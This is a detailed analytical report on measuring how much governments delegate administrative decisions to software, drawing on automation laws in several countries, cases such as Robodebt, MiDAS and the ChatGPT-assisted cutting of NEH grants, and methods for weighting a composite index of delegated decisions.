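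The lack of an announcement is also only weak evidence that officials still make a decision by hand. If 90% of new rule-based systems start without an announcement, and 97% of the decisions that officials still make by hand also have none, the likelihood ratio is 0.93. A 20% forecast that a decision has been automated would fall only to about 19%.

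## Laws that permit a decision without an official

Laws that let software decide are easy to date because parliaments publish them, but they are not always an early sign of delegation. In several countries the software was in use before the law passed, and in Germany agencies have made little use of a rule passed in 2017. How much a new law shows about delegation depends on what agencies could already do without it.

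### Three forms of permission

The table gives one example of each form, translated or paraphrased.

| Form | Law | Operative rule |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Sweden, Administrative Procedure Act, section 28 | One official, several officials together or an automated procedure may make a decision |
| Only where there is no discretion | Germany, Administrative Procedure Act, section 35a | An authority may issue a decision entirely by automatic means if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment |
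| Agency by agency | Australia, Social Security (Administration) Act, section 6A | The head of the department may arrange for computer programs to make decisions under social security law, which then count as the head's own |

The Swedish rule has been in force since July 2018. It doesn't distinguish between approvals and refusals, or between written rules and learned models. It doesn't apply to certain municipal matters, which section 2 of *The Administrative Procedure Act* (Government of Sweden, 2017) exempts from sections 23 to 49.

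The first of the two conditions in Germany's section 35a is that another law must allow the decision. The section therefore permits no particular decision by itself, and a forecaster should watch for laws that do. Tax offices have their own permission in the Fiscal Code, which allows software in Baden-Württemberg to close tax cases without an official.

Austria has a similar requirement for a different reason. Ferrari Zumbini explains that written decisions there need an authorised person's signature. The Constitutional Court therefore held that automated decisions require a specific law that waives the signature and makes the authority accountable. The federal tax act does this by treating automated decisions as approved by the authority. The court's rulings concerned systems that apply fixed rules, and Austrian lawyers still disagree about AI.

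The Netherlands has no general law permitting automated decisions. According to Verboeket and van den Brink, the prevailing view is that authorities may use algorithms for their tasks unless a law provides otherwise. On this view, a Dutch agency may automate a decision without a new statute. Parliament has also passed many rules for particular fields, such as traffic fines and social security.

Finland's 2023 reform combines the first two forms. Any authority may use it, but under section 53e, in Finlex's *Administrative law* (2003), software may decide a matter only if it "does not include matters that require case-specific consideration" or if an official has already considered those matters. Decisions of the second kind are not delegated on the authority scale, because an official has acted on the case. A Finnish count of "automated" decisions would need to separate the two kinds.

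The Finnish law also treats refusals more strictly than approvals. Software may refuse a person's request only if that person can demand a correction free of charge, and software may not decide that demand. A decision that grants the request and affects no one else does not need this safeguard. Hirvonen (2023) noted that the bill covered only rule-based automation, and the act accordingly requires processing rules to be written in advance.

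Finnish authorities must also publish a "deployment decision" for each automated procedure. PRH, the patent and registration office, points out that the law excludes software that only drafts a decision for an official. A list of deployment decisions would therefore be much closer to a count of delegated decisions than most algorithm registers, provided researchers remove the procedures in which an official makes the judgement.

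### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Italy's Law 132 of September 2025, the first national AI law in Europe, shows that a law's title is a poor guide to how much decision-making it delegates. Article 14 instructs public bodies to use AI to work faster and improve services, but it also requires AI to be "instrumental and supportive of administrative activities" and leaves the decision with a person, who alone remains responsible. Italy could therefore adopt AI widely under this law without any of it rising above grade 2.

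Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the rule on decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The old rule, the British version of GDPR Article 22, allowed such decisions only on the basis of a contract, a law or the person's explicit consent. The new rule generally permits them if the person receives information about the decision and can comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as the health records in many disability claims.

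The act removes an obstacle to automated decisions but doesn't specify any decision that software will now make. British public bodies could already use AI in their ordinary work unless another rule forbade it, an arrangement Ferrari Zumbini calls "negative authorisation". The software that refuses English student loans had also been running for years before the act passed. A rise in automated decisions after 2025 would be evidence of the act's effect only if it occurred mainly among the kinds of decision that the old rule had restricted.

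Australia already has many permissions like the one in the table. After a royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework, the government consulted on one between November 2024 and January 2025. The framework would apply common safeguards to powers now scattered across many acts. If it only adds notices and review rights to existing powers, it will improve protection but will not be evidence that agencies are about to delegate more.

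The EU's AI Act also regulates systems without giving national agencies a new power to decide. It classes listed uses of AI as high-risk and requires risk management, technical documentation and human supervision. *The Law of the Algorithmic State in Central and Eastern Europe* (Infantino and Bussani, 2025) observes that almost all the listed uses involve public bodies. The uses include assessing welfare eligibility and examining applications for asylum, visas and residence permits. The list covers systems that advise as well as systems that decide, so the high-risk label alone does not determine a system's grade.

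The act, as adopted in 2024, applied these duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. The Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 would postpone them until 2 December 2027 at the latest. For forecasts that use the duties as a deadline, the consolidated text of the act is a better source for the date, since many guides still give the original one.

The act also requires an EU database of high-risk systems, which could eventually supply comparable entries from every member state. But systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section closed to the public, as Peljto and colleagues explain. A researcher could therefore look up a welfare system but could not tell from the public entries whether a member state uses a system to assess visa applications.

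The definition of AI creates another gap. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines list logistic regression, a common statistical method for calculating risk scores, as an example of what is not AI, but they count expert systems, which apply knowledge that people have written down, as AI. The guidelines state that no exhaustive list is possible. Two agencies with similar eligibility software might disagree about whether to register it, and many of the rule-based systems that already refuse people could be missing from the database.

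### The finding that law and adoption are unrelated

The broadest evidence on whether these laws affect automation comes from *Automating Administrative Decisions in Europe and the United States* (Infantino, Conticelli and Ferrari Zumbini, 2025), which compared 20 European legal systems and the United States. The article reports large differences both in regulation and in how much public bodies had automated, but the two "do not appear to be correlated". Regulation and adoption had little effect on each other.

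The group published its country studies in the *Italian Journal of Public Law*. A 2025 issue covers 12 countries in Central and Eastern Europe, and a 2026 volume covers 11 legal systems, including eight other European countries, China and the United States. Together they cover 20 European countries, so the finding is probably based on largely the same national reports. If so, it leaves out Sweden and Finland, which have two of the clearest general permissions in Europe.

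The 2026 volume ranks adoption in broad groups:

| Level of automation | Legal systems |
|---|---|
| Very high | China, United States, Estonia |
| Average | France, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, United Kingdom |
| Low or cautious | Austria, Germany |

This ranking supports the finding if only general laws are counted. None of the three heaviest users has a general law authorising automated decisions, while Germany has had section 35a since 2017 and makes very limited use of it. But Estonia permits automated decisions in its laws for individual fields, and counting those would put it among the countries that have both permission and heavy use.

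Spain also fits the finding poorly. It has a legal definition of automated administrative action, and Ferrari Zumbini, who co-wrote the article, later concluded that Spain's detailed rules had encouraged widespread use. Comparing Spanish regions would test the finding better than comparing whole countries. Galicia has a law promoting algorithms in public bodies, while Aragon prohibits automated decisions that involve subjective criteria. Researchers could measure what share of the same type of decision was automated in each region before and after its law.

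### How the project measured adoption

*Automated Administrative Decisions and Comparative Studies* (Ferrari Zumbini, 2026) describes a questionnaire and seven hypothetical cases, which national experts answered for their own legal systems. The purpose was to find out whether automation caused similar problems in different countries and how the law protected people. This is a sensible way to compare rights of appeal, but it doesn't count decisions, so it gives only a rough impression of how much each government has automated.

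Infantino and Bussani acknowledge that clear data on the technology were often missing for the 12 Central and Eastern European countries, so many reporters interviewed officials. They add that the reporters had no agreed definitions of automation or AI, and that another expert from the same country might have given a different description.

Even the legal half of the comparison is uncertain. Infantino and Bussani quote the Latvian reporter as writing that Latvia's Administrative Procedure Law neither provides for nor prohibits automated decisions. In *The Law of the Algorithmic State in Central and Eastern Europe*, published in the same issue, Ferrari Zumbini and Conticelli (2025) write that Latvia amended that law to allow them explicitly. The difference may come from confusing the general law with the separate rules on traffic and tax offences, but Latvia's column in the comparison depends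 on which account is correct.

Ferrari Zumbini and Conticelli describe use clearly enough to sort seven of the 12 countries. The new calculation in the table below compares use with whether, according to them, the country had amended its general procedural legislation to take account of automation or AI.

| | Extensive use | Limited use |
|---|---|---|
| Amended | Latvia, Lithuania, Turkey | Albania |
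| Not amended | Poland | Romania, Serbia |

Three of the four countries with amended laws were heavy users, compared with one of the three without. This suggests a relationship, but if there were none, a split at least this favourable to the amended group would still occur 37% of the time. The categories are also loose. Ferrari Zumbini and Conticelli's examples for Poland are waste management, traffic control and smart cities, which mostly involve no binding decisions, and their examples for Turkey include chatbots. Latvia and Lithuania are stronger cases because both use automation for tax and traffic offences and specifically permit it.

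With 21 legal systems, a correlation must reach about 0.43 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of this size would detect it only about a quarter of the time, even with perfect measurements. Errors in ranking adoption would usually make the relationship look weaker. The finding is therefore good evidence that laws don't largely determine how much governments automate, but it can't rule out a moderate effect.

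The type of case may matter more than the form of the law. The reporters identified tax as strongly affected by digital change in ten of the 12 countries, transport or traffic in nine, and welfare in four. Infantino and Bussani note that officials in the heavily affected areas typically have little or no discretion. Such cases are easy to automate, and it is easy to write a law permitting their automation, so tax could have both the law and the automation without either having caused the other.

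### Laws that follow the software

The timing of automation often suggests that laws permitting it are poor leading indicators. Swedish agencies began automating decisions about four decades before section 28 took effect in 2018. The national audit office's count is for 2019, so someone who compared only those two years could wrongly credit the law with the whole total.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale in Finland. Traficom, the transport and communications agency, was already making automated decisions before the new rules took effect on 1 May 2023. Agencies had 18 months, until the start of November 2024, to make existing procedures comply and publish their deployment decisions. Counting those documents by date would therefore show a sharp rise in automation in 2023 and 2024, even though much of that automation was older. The reform could have reduced automation if some agencies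 switched off procedures that did not meet the new requirements.

Verboeket and van den Brink find that in the Netherlands, too, some laws permitted the use of an algorithm only after the authority had begun using it. They cite provisions in the traffic penalties act and in the law on work and income agencies. A more recent act on data processing by partnerships of public and private bodies likewise created a legal basis and safeguards for processing that already existed. Because Dutch laws often followed practice, their dates are poor estimates of when software began making the decisions.

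Agencies sometimes automate decisions without legal permission, and the law is never changed to allow it. The Slovenian reporters thought that the tax authority's automated decisions on taxpayers' presumed income very probably broke the existing legal requirements, but nobody had challenged them. The lack of a law permitting automation is therefore weak evidence that officials still decide, especially where few people take agencies to court.

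Researchers could build a better test than the existing rankings by recording, for each type of decision in each country, when the law first allowed automation and when software first decided without an official. If software usually followed within a few years of the law, legal permission would be a useful leading indicator of automation. If software often came first, the law would mainly confirm existing practice. Finland would be a good place to start, using counts from 2022 and 2025.

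### How much weight to give a new statute

How much weight a new legal permission deserves in a forecast depends first on whether the agency could already automate the decision lawfully. Dutch agencies often can, so a new permission deserves little weight there. German agencies can do so only if another law allows it, so a law that opens a named type of decision to automation deserves much more. The weight then depends on whether the law covers refusals or penalties, whether it covers learned models, and when it takes effect.

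The figures below are invented because nobody has published the dates needed to calculate real ones. Success means that software starts making the named type of decision without an official within three years. The last row covers only decisions by learned models, which have a much lower starting probability.

| New law | Successes preceded by such a law | Failures preceded by such a law | Likelihood ratio | Forecast before | Forecast after |
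|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms a power agencies already had | 30% | 25% | 1.2 | 10% | 12% |
| Lifts a ban on a named decision, for written rules | 48% | 8% | 6 | 10% | 40% |
| Lets a learned model refuse or penalise | 40% | 2% | 20 | 2% | 29% |

The last kind of law, which would expressly let a learned model refuse benefits or impose fines, deserves the most weight because it would go against most of the rules described here. Finland requires written processing rules, Italy keeps AI in a supporting role, and Germany excludes decisions that call for judgement, where a learned model would have most to add. In late 2024, Latvia was planning to ban machine learning in cases about administrative offences. A parliament that passed such a law would have to reject this caution openly, and would probably have a particular agency's plans in mind.

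Sweden's section 28 and Australia's section 6A do not specify how the software must work, so an agency there might argue that its existing permission already covers a learned model. Data protection law and the duty to give reasons could still prevent this. In those countries, the first sign forecasters see of a learned model being used may be a change in the technology field of a register entry, without a new statute.

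## Court cases, inquiries and cancelled systems

When researchers ask an agency whether software made a decision, they may get a vague answer or none. In a lawsuit or formal inquiry, the agency often has to hand over emails and spreadsheets, and its officials may have to testify under oath. Lawsuits and inquiries therefore provide the best evidence on individual systems, but they are a poor guide to how many decisions governments have automated, because most automated decisions never reach a judge and the rest can take years to get there.

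### Humanities grants cut with ChatGPT

In April 2025, the US government ended more than 1,400 grants that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had awarded to scholars, writers and institutions. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting team, ran the process. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, McMahon (2026), the judge in the resulting lawsuits, described how they chose which grants to end.

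Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities had already rated grants for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the president had ordered agencies to stop funding. Justin Fox, an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), looked for more grants to end among those staff had not linked to DEI. He gave ChatGPT a short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and stay under 120 characters, but did not define DEI. ChatGPT answered yes for a project to digitise old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra and for a museum of ornamental metalwork. Fox combined its answers with the staff ratings in the final lists and sent termination letters.

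The system gets grade 2 because officials drew up the lists and sent the letters, but their review was nominal. The judge found no evidence that either man had meaningfully checked ChatGPT's reasons, and the government could not name one grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT. The lack of overrides would prove little by itself, but errors as obvious as the one about the Boston Pops got through, and neither man had read the grant applications. The government ended 1,057 grants solely because of the DEI label. Since the lists also included staff ratings, the number that depended on ChatGPT was probably lower.

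The government's first submission, of 27 documents, included almost none of this and did not mention AI. The judge then ordered a fuller record and allowed discovery, in which each side can demand documents and question witnesses before a ruling. The government produced about 3,700 more documents. Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, whose name was on the letters, testified that he had not known about ChatGPT. He could therefore have honestly answered no if a survey had asked him whether the agency used AI to select grants.

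The judge's legal conclusions are less useful for grading. The government argued that ChatGPT, not the government, had classified the grants by viewpoint. The judge replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument". That settles who is responsible, but it would be equally true of a system that decided alone. As with the SCHUFA judgment, a coder should rely on the findings about what people did with the output.

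The judge ruled that the terminations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no authority to make them. Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026), a law firm's summary, dates the order to 7 May 2026. The case is now on appeal, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover overpaid benefits. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* explains that the scheme divided a person's yearly income, taken from tax records, by 26 and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight. If the two did not match, it automatically raised a debt. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. The scheme would calculate an income of A$1,000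 for every fortnight, including those when they earned nothing.

A debt is a binding decision, so a system that raises debts without an official gets grade 5. Robodebt was also rule-based. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the royal commission on the scheme as finding that the coded rules stayed in place until people changed them. But the commission described the removal of "the human element" as a feature of the scheme "at its outset", and staff may have taken a larger part later, so coders should grade each year separately.

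The published totals differ. *Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for a royal commission, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. The 526,000 figure may include people whose debts were not based on averaged income, a group that the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) treats separately. None of these figures is a count of decisions, because one person could have several debts.

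The number of letters sent is an even worse substitute. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* reports that by late 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 automated notifications a week, a rate of over a million a year. The court notice describes such notifications as asking people to check or confirm their income, and a debt could follow later.

APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, records heavy public criticism of Robodebt by the end of 2016. The government continued until November 2019, when it announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. A class action begun in 2019 was settled without a trial. In 2022 the government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which obtained over 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses (Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023). Even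 so, the commission wrote that it had so little direct evidence of what had happened that it had to rely heavily on emails and briefs.

The class action lawyers had not seen important evidence that the government later gave the royal commission. According to the court notice, this evidence was not relevant to the claim they had made. Parties to a lawsuit normally have to disclose only evidence relevant to the claim, while a royal commission can investigate the whole scheme. The new evidence led to a second case and settlement. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the court approved the settlement, which includes A$475 million in compensation, on 23 June 2026. The first payments for individually assessed claims are due in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

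### Benefit cancellations that nobody chose

Many Australian job seekers must attend appointments and apply for jobs to keep their benefits. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, an official decided whether someone who repeatedly failed to do so had a reasonable excuse (*Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, 2025). If not, the official recorded the failure and the computer system immediately cancelled the payment.

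Until April 2022, the law required cancellation at that point. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate. The agencies kept the same software and procedures, and no official did so. The system cancelled the payments of 964 people before the employment department paused these cancellations in July 2024. Another 45 people lost their payments later under a different section of the act.

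These cancellations do not count as delegated on the authority scale, although the Ombudsman calls them automated. The system gets grade 1 or 2 because the outcome depended on an official's judgement of the person's excuse. In April 2022 the entry in the legal discretion field changed, but the grade did not. Researchers who treat the new choice as a separate decision would give that decision grade 5, because the software cancelled the payment without anyone making the choice. With so few cases, the difference would hardly affect a national total.

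Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising the department on something else. The agencies' quality checks had missed it because staff assumed the automation complied with the law. The department took almost ten months to pause the cancellations and did not tell the Ombudsman until late 2024. The Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful and recommended that they not resume until the department had fixed the errors. A second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), examined how the agencies were fixing the problems. The department accepted the recommendations that applied to it, according to DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025).

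The figure of 964 covers only one penalty under one provision. The Antipoverty Centre's *Damning Ombudsman report shows government must stop Centrelink payment suspensions* reports hundreds of thousands of payment suspensions in the first quarter of 2025 alone. Some or all of these suspensions may have involved software, but the first inquiry was not about them.

### Rulings in Michigan, the Netherlands and Canada

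Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. Until August 2015, it could find a claimant guilty of fraud and impose a penalty without any action by staff, which is grade 5. The agency later reviewed 22,427 of these findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the state's supreme court allowed claimants to seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to pay US$20 million.

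The Dutch SyRI system combined data from several public bodies to flag people who might be committing fraud. It was grade 2 because an investigation had to follow before anyone lost a benefit. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind it violated the right to private life. The judges objected that they could not check how the risk model worked because the government had not disclosed it. Without those details, a coder learns less from this case than from the American grants case. The claimants also did not need to establish how many people the system had flagged, because they were challenging the legislation itself.

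In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), an applicant for a work permit argued that the immigration department's Chinook software had made the decision. Canada's Federal Court held that a visa officer had made it, although software had assembled some of the input. The ruling supports a grade of 1 or 2 for Chinook, but it doesn't show how carefully officers generally read the files. Researchers could not find Chinook by name in Canada's AI register.

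| System | Authority grade | Affected | In use from | Ruling or report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | 5 | About 21,000 wrong fraud findings | 2013 | State supreme court, 2022 |
| SyRI | 2 | No count | 2014 | District court, 2020 |
| Robodebt | 5 | About 433,000 people | 2015 | Royal commission, 2023 |
| Australian benefit cancellations | 1 or 2 | 964 people, then 45 more | 2022 (change of law) | Ombudsman, 2025 |
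| ChatGPT and US humanities grants | 2, nominal review | Up to 1,057 grants | 2025 | Federal court, 2026 |

Only MiDAS and Robodebt clearly made delegated decisions. A count of "algorithm cases" would give all five systems the same weight.

### Why most systems never produce a judgment

A system appears in published case law only if it harms someone who finds out about it, sues and gets a ruling that the court publishes. Many people never find out. The termination letter that the American judge quoted does not mention ChatGPT, so a grant holder could not have learned of its use from the letter.

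Settlements also reduce the number of cases that courts decide. The Australian government settled the first Robodebt case without a trial and the second without admitting liability. Rules on appeals can have the same effect. De Bellis, in *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, compares 11 legal systems using hypothetical cases. In France, Germany and the Netherlands, someone who disputes an automated tax decision must first challenge it with the authorities. This can correct errors sooner, but errors corrected this way never reach a judge.

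How much a case reveals also depends on the country. De Bellis reports that Dutch courts require an authority to disclose the data and assumptions behind an automated decision fully and promptly. In France, a taxpayer accused of fraud could not obtain the algorithm's source code, because the law makes an exception to disclosure for the prevention of offences. One country may therefore have fewer informative judgments than another because of its procedures.

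Suppose 200 systems make unlawful decisions. The people affected find out about 60 of them and sue over 12. Eight of those cases settle, courts rule on the other four, and a public database includes two of the rulings. If more lawyers became interested and people sued over 24 systems, with the same shares of cases settled and rulings published, the number of rulings in the database would double to four without any change in the systems.

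### Turning rulings into an indicator

Researchers can find judgments in free national databases such as AustLII in Australia, CanLII in Canada and Find Case Law in the United Kingdom. CourtListener has many American federal filings, and Rechtspraak.nl has a selection of Dutch judgments. George Washington University keeps a database of AI litigation, but it may leave out rule-based systems like Robodebt. Searches should therefore include terms such as "computer program" and "automated decision", as well as statutory provisions that permit automated decisions, such as section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act. Inquiry and ombudsman reports need a separate search.

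The best unit to count is a system for which a court or inquiry has established who made the decision. Court filings contain only allegations, and counting them would count some systems several times. The humanities grants led to two lawsuits, a preliminary injunction, a ruling on the missing documents, a final judgment and an appeal, but they involved only one use of ChatGPT. For each system, researchers should record the grade, the type of decision and the years in use. They should also record whether the finding comes from a ruling on the merits, a procedural ruling or an inquiry, since a judge who grants an injunction may not yet know how the system worked.

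Each system should count towards the year it began making decisions, so Robodebt belongs in 2015, even though the royal commission reported in 2023. For the five systems in the table, the delay between the start date and the ruling or report ranged from about one to nine years, with a median of six. These are well-known cases, so the delay for others may be longer or shorter. Either way, the delay means that counts for recent years will be too low. For example, if a third of the systems that eventually reach a ruling do so within four years, and courts have so far ruled on four systems that started in 2022, the eventual total would be about 12.

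Rulings may also increase because more money is available for litigation. A commercial funder helped pay for the second Robodebt case, and the claimants' side planned to ask the court to approve A$71.25 million as the funder's commission. The prospect of such payments could lead to more cases against governments even if their use of software had not changed.

To allow for this, researchers can compare rulings on automated decisions with all rulings against the same agencies. Suppose rulings on automated decisions rise from 10 to 20 a year while all rulings rise from 1,000 to 1,600. If automated decisions had kept their 1% share, there would have been 16 rulings on them, so general growth in litigation would account for six of the ten additional rulings. The other four might reflect more delegation, or lawyers who had learned to look for algorithms.

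A reversal on appeal usually affects whether a decision was lawful, not whether software made it. When the Dutch Supreme Court overturned the ruling on inspection fines in 2016, it did not change how automated the fines were. The system should stay in the count with a new entry for its legal status, and researchers should change its grade only if the higher court rejects the findings about what officials did. The same would apply if the American appeals court overturned the judgment on the humanities grants.

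### Cancelled systems

Governments also stop using software for reasons other than court rulings. In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Joanna Redden and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab, a research group in Cardiff, studied 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Agencies most often did so because they doubted that the system was effective. Other reasons included protests, critical press coverage and legal action.

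The study shows why systems end, but it cannot be used to calculate a cancellation rate because nobody knows how many comparable systems continued. The 61 cancelled systems are also unlikely to be a complete count. Das and colleagues cite other work by Redden that found government algorithms hard to trace because records are fragmented and agencies volunteer little information. If an agency ends a failed pilot without announcing it, researchers may find no record of it.

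A recent Dutch case shows that an advisory system can fail for years without a lawsuit exposing it. The probation service used risk tools in about 44,000 cases a year, and judges used the resulting reports to decide on sentences and early release. In February 2026, justice ministry inspectors found that the system was wrong 20% of the time, according to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026). If that rate applied to every case, about 8,800 assessments a year would be wrong.

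One of the tools, Oxrec, relied on old data about Swedish prisoners. Since 2018, the service had also swapped the formulas for convicted people and suspects. Oxrec did not properly account for drug use and left out serious psychological problems. In most cases these faults understated the risk, and a prisoner who gets a favourable report has little reason to challenge it. The service has stopped using the tools while it reviews its approach. Because judges made the decisions, the suspension reduces advisory use but not the number of delegated decisions.

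### Adoption minus withdrawal

Net delegation is adoption minus withdrawal. For a given year:

change in delegated decision types = newly delegated + resumed − withdrawn

Suppose a government starts the year with 50 types of decision that software makes without an official. It adds six, resumes one that it had paused, and withdraws four, so it ends the year with 53. If the four withdrawn types accounted for 500,000 decisions a year and the seven added or resumed types account for 200,000, the government now delegates 300,000 fewer decisions a year, even though it delegates more types.

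Counting decision types is important here because software and delegation can end separately. Michigan stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases alone in 2015 but kept the software, so a list of cancelled systems could miss that withdrawal. An agency might also scrap an old program and let its replacement make the same decisions, in which case the list would include a cancelled system although no delegation had been withdrawn. Retirements in the US inventory raise the same problem, because a retired entry does not show who or what took over the work.

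Some withdrawals affect only part of a decision type. After Brazil barred refusals based on declared work alone, its benefits software could still refuse applications on other grounds. The decision type therefore stays in the count, and the change appears in the number of automated refusals. Poland's profiling of job seekers, which ended in 2019, would count as a withdrawal only if the profiles took effect without a clerk confirming them.

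Pauses need their own status and date. If a pause ends, the decision type should be listed as "resumed" so that forecasters do not mistake it for new adoption. The Australian cancellations would need particular care because, if they resumed with an official considering each person's circumstances, payments would stop as before but an official would make the decision. The order to reinstate the American humanities grants is a different case because it restores the grants without bringing back the use of ChatGPT to select them for cancellation.

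## Combining the indicators into one estimate

To estimate what share of decisions a government has delegated, researchers first work out a range for each class of decision, such as fines or benefits, and then decide how much each class should count in the total.

### A range for one class of decision

The formula below is new. For one class of decision in one year, N is the number of decisions, A is the number delegated (grades 3 to 5), R is the number that officials make on a system's recommendation, and f is the share of R under nominal review:

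lower bound = A / N

upper bound = (A + fR) / N

The lower bound leaves out decisions under nominal review, and the upper bound adds them. Only evidence about how officials review cases can close the gap between the two, and a low override rate is not enough. Without that evidence, the upper bound should use f = 1, which treats every review as nominal. Collecting more cases will not close the gap, because it is not sampling error.

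In the invented example below, f is 0.5 in every class, and officials decide the remaining cases without a recommendation.

| Class | Decisions (N) | Delegated (A) | Recommended (R) | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines | 8,000,000 | 7,600,000 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| Benefits | 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 500,000 | 30% | 55% |
| Permits | 100,000 | 0 | 40,000 | 0% | 20% |

For benefits, the upper bound is (300,000 + 0.5 × 500,000) / 1,000,000, or 55%. The next table combines the classes in three ways.

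| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Every case counts equally | 7,900,000 / 9,100,000 = 87% | 8,170,000 / 9,100,000 = 90% |
| Every class counts equally | (95 + 30 + 0) / 3 = 42% | (95 + 55 + 20) / 3 = 57% |
| Every case counts equally, without fines | 300,000 / 1,100,000 = 27% | 570,000 / 1,100,000 = 52% |

The same data could therefore support a headline of 87% or 27%. Errors in the data matter much less than the choice of method. Switching between counting every case equally and counting every class equally moves the lower bound by 45 points. If software really made 40% of the benefit decisions instead of 30%, the lower bound would rise by only about one point when cases count equally and about three when classes do. Even moving f from 0 to 1 raises the upper bound by 6 points when cases count equally and 30 when classes do.

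The weights matter more than the data in this example because the share of decisions made by software differs so much between classes. If software made half the decisions in every class, any set of weights would give 50%.

### Choosing the weights

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes weights as "essentially value judgements" whatever method is used to set them, and this applies to equal weights too.

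Counting every case equally suits readers who want to know what share of a government's decisions software makes, but it gives fines 88% of the weight, so benefits and permits have little effect on the total. In its discussion of one way to rank countries, the handbook warns that a component with more than half the weight can determine the result.

Counting every class equally avoids this but makes one permit worth as much as 80 fines, because there are 80 times as many fines. Few people would choose that ratio. In *Mashup Indices of Development*, Ravallion (2011) found a similar hidden trade-off in the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income with life expectancy and schooling. Its formula implied that an extra year of life was worth about $0.50 in Zimbabwe and almost $9,000 in the richest countries. Equal class weights also make the estimate depend on how researchers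 define the classes. If they split fines into parking and speeding, each 95% delegated, the lower bound rises from 42% to 55% even though no decision has changed.

Weighting by money gives more influence to decisions involving more money. If the average fine is €100, the average benefit €5,000 a year and the average permit worth €20,000 to the applicant, the range is 29% to 50%. This assumes that delegated cases involve the same average amounts as other cases in their class. Agencies often automate the simplest cases, which may also be the smallest, so adding up the actual amounts is better. Permits are even harder to value because most have no obvious price.

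Severity weights can account for losses that money doesn't measure. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a study of laws on misinformation, assigns a weight of 1 to a state's power to order a correction, 2 to its power to remove content, 3 to fines and 5 to imprisonment. The three-class example gives 76% to 83% with invented weights of 1 for a fine, 2 for a permit and 3 for a benefit. Someone who thinks that losing a benefit is 20 times as bad as a fine would get a much lower figure, and no data can show which weights are right.

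Weighting decisions by legal discretion helps measure how much judgement has passed to software, because where the law leaves no choice, an official and a correct program should reach the same result. If that is true of fines but not of the other two classes, giving fines a weight of zero produces the 27% to 52% in the table. But discretion also makes decisions hard to automate, so a measure that ignores cases without it could stay near zero while software took over most of a government's routine work.

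### Publishing a small table

The best argument for a single index is that people will read it. The OECD handbook notes that one figure is easier to interpret than many and helps draw attention to a subject. It also warns that an index can hide serious failings in one of its parts. Ravallion doubts that many such indices add much to a "dashboard" that shows the parts separately.

For delegation, a short table with separate columns for rule-based and learned systems is better. The table below adds one invented detail to the example, that a learned model makes 10,000 of the 300,000 delegated benefit decisions.

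| Class | Decisions | Delegated, written rules | Delegated, learned model | Delegated or nominally reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines | 8,000,000 | 95% | 0% | 95% |
| Benefits | 1,000,000 | 29% | 1% | Up to 55% |
| Permits | 100,000 | 0% | 0% | Up to 20% |

If the learned model took over another 20,000 benefit decisions from officials, its share of benefit decisions would triple to 3%, but the case-weighted total would rise by only 0.2 points, which most readers would dismiss as noise. Where the figures exist, the table should also separate approvals from refusals.

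Anyone who publishes a total as well should keep its weights fixed over time. If the number of fines grew from 8 million to 10 million and 95% of them were still delegated, the case-weighted lower bound would rise from 86.8% to 88.3% even if no agency automated anything new. Applying the first year's case numbers to each later year's shares removes this effect.

*Ratings and rankings* (2011) shows that the weight assigned to each component of an index usually differs from that component's actual influence. Suppose every country delegates between 94% and 96% of its fines but between 0% and 60% of its permits. Even with equal weights, permits would largely determine the countries' ranking, because the delegated share of fines hardly varies.

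### Testing how much the choices matter

The OECD handbook recommends recalculating an index under different assumptions. For a total of delegated decisions, the most useful tests are leaving out each class of decision in turn, changing the weights, varying each agency's figures within their likely error, and treating missing data differently.

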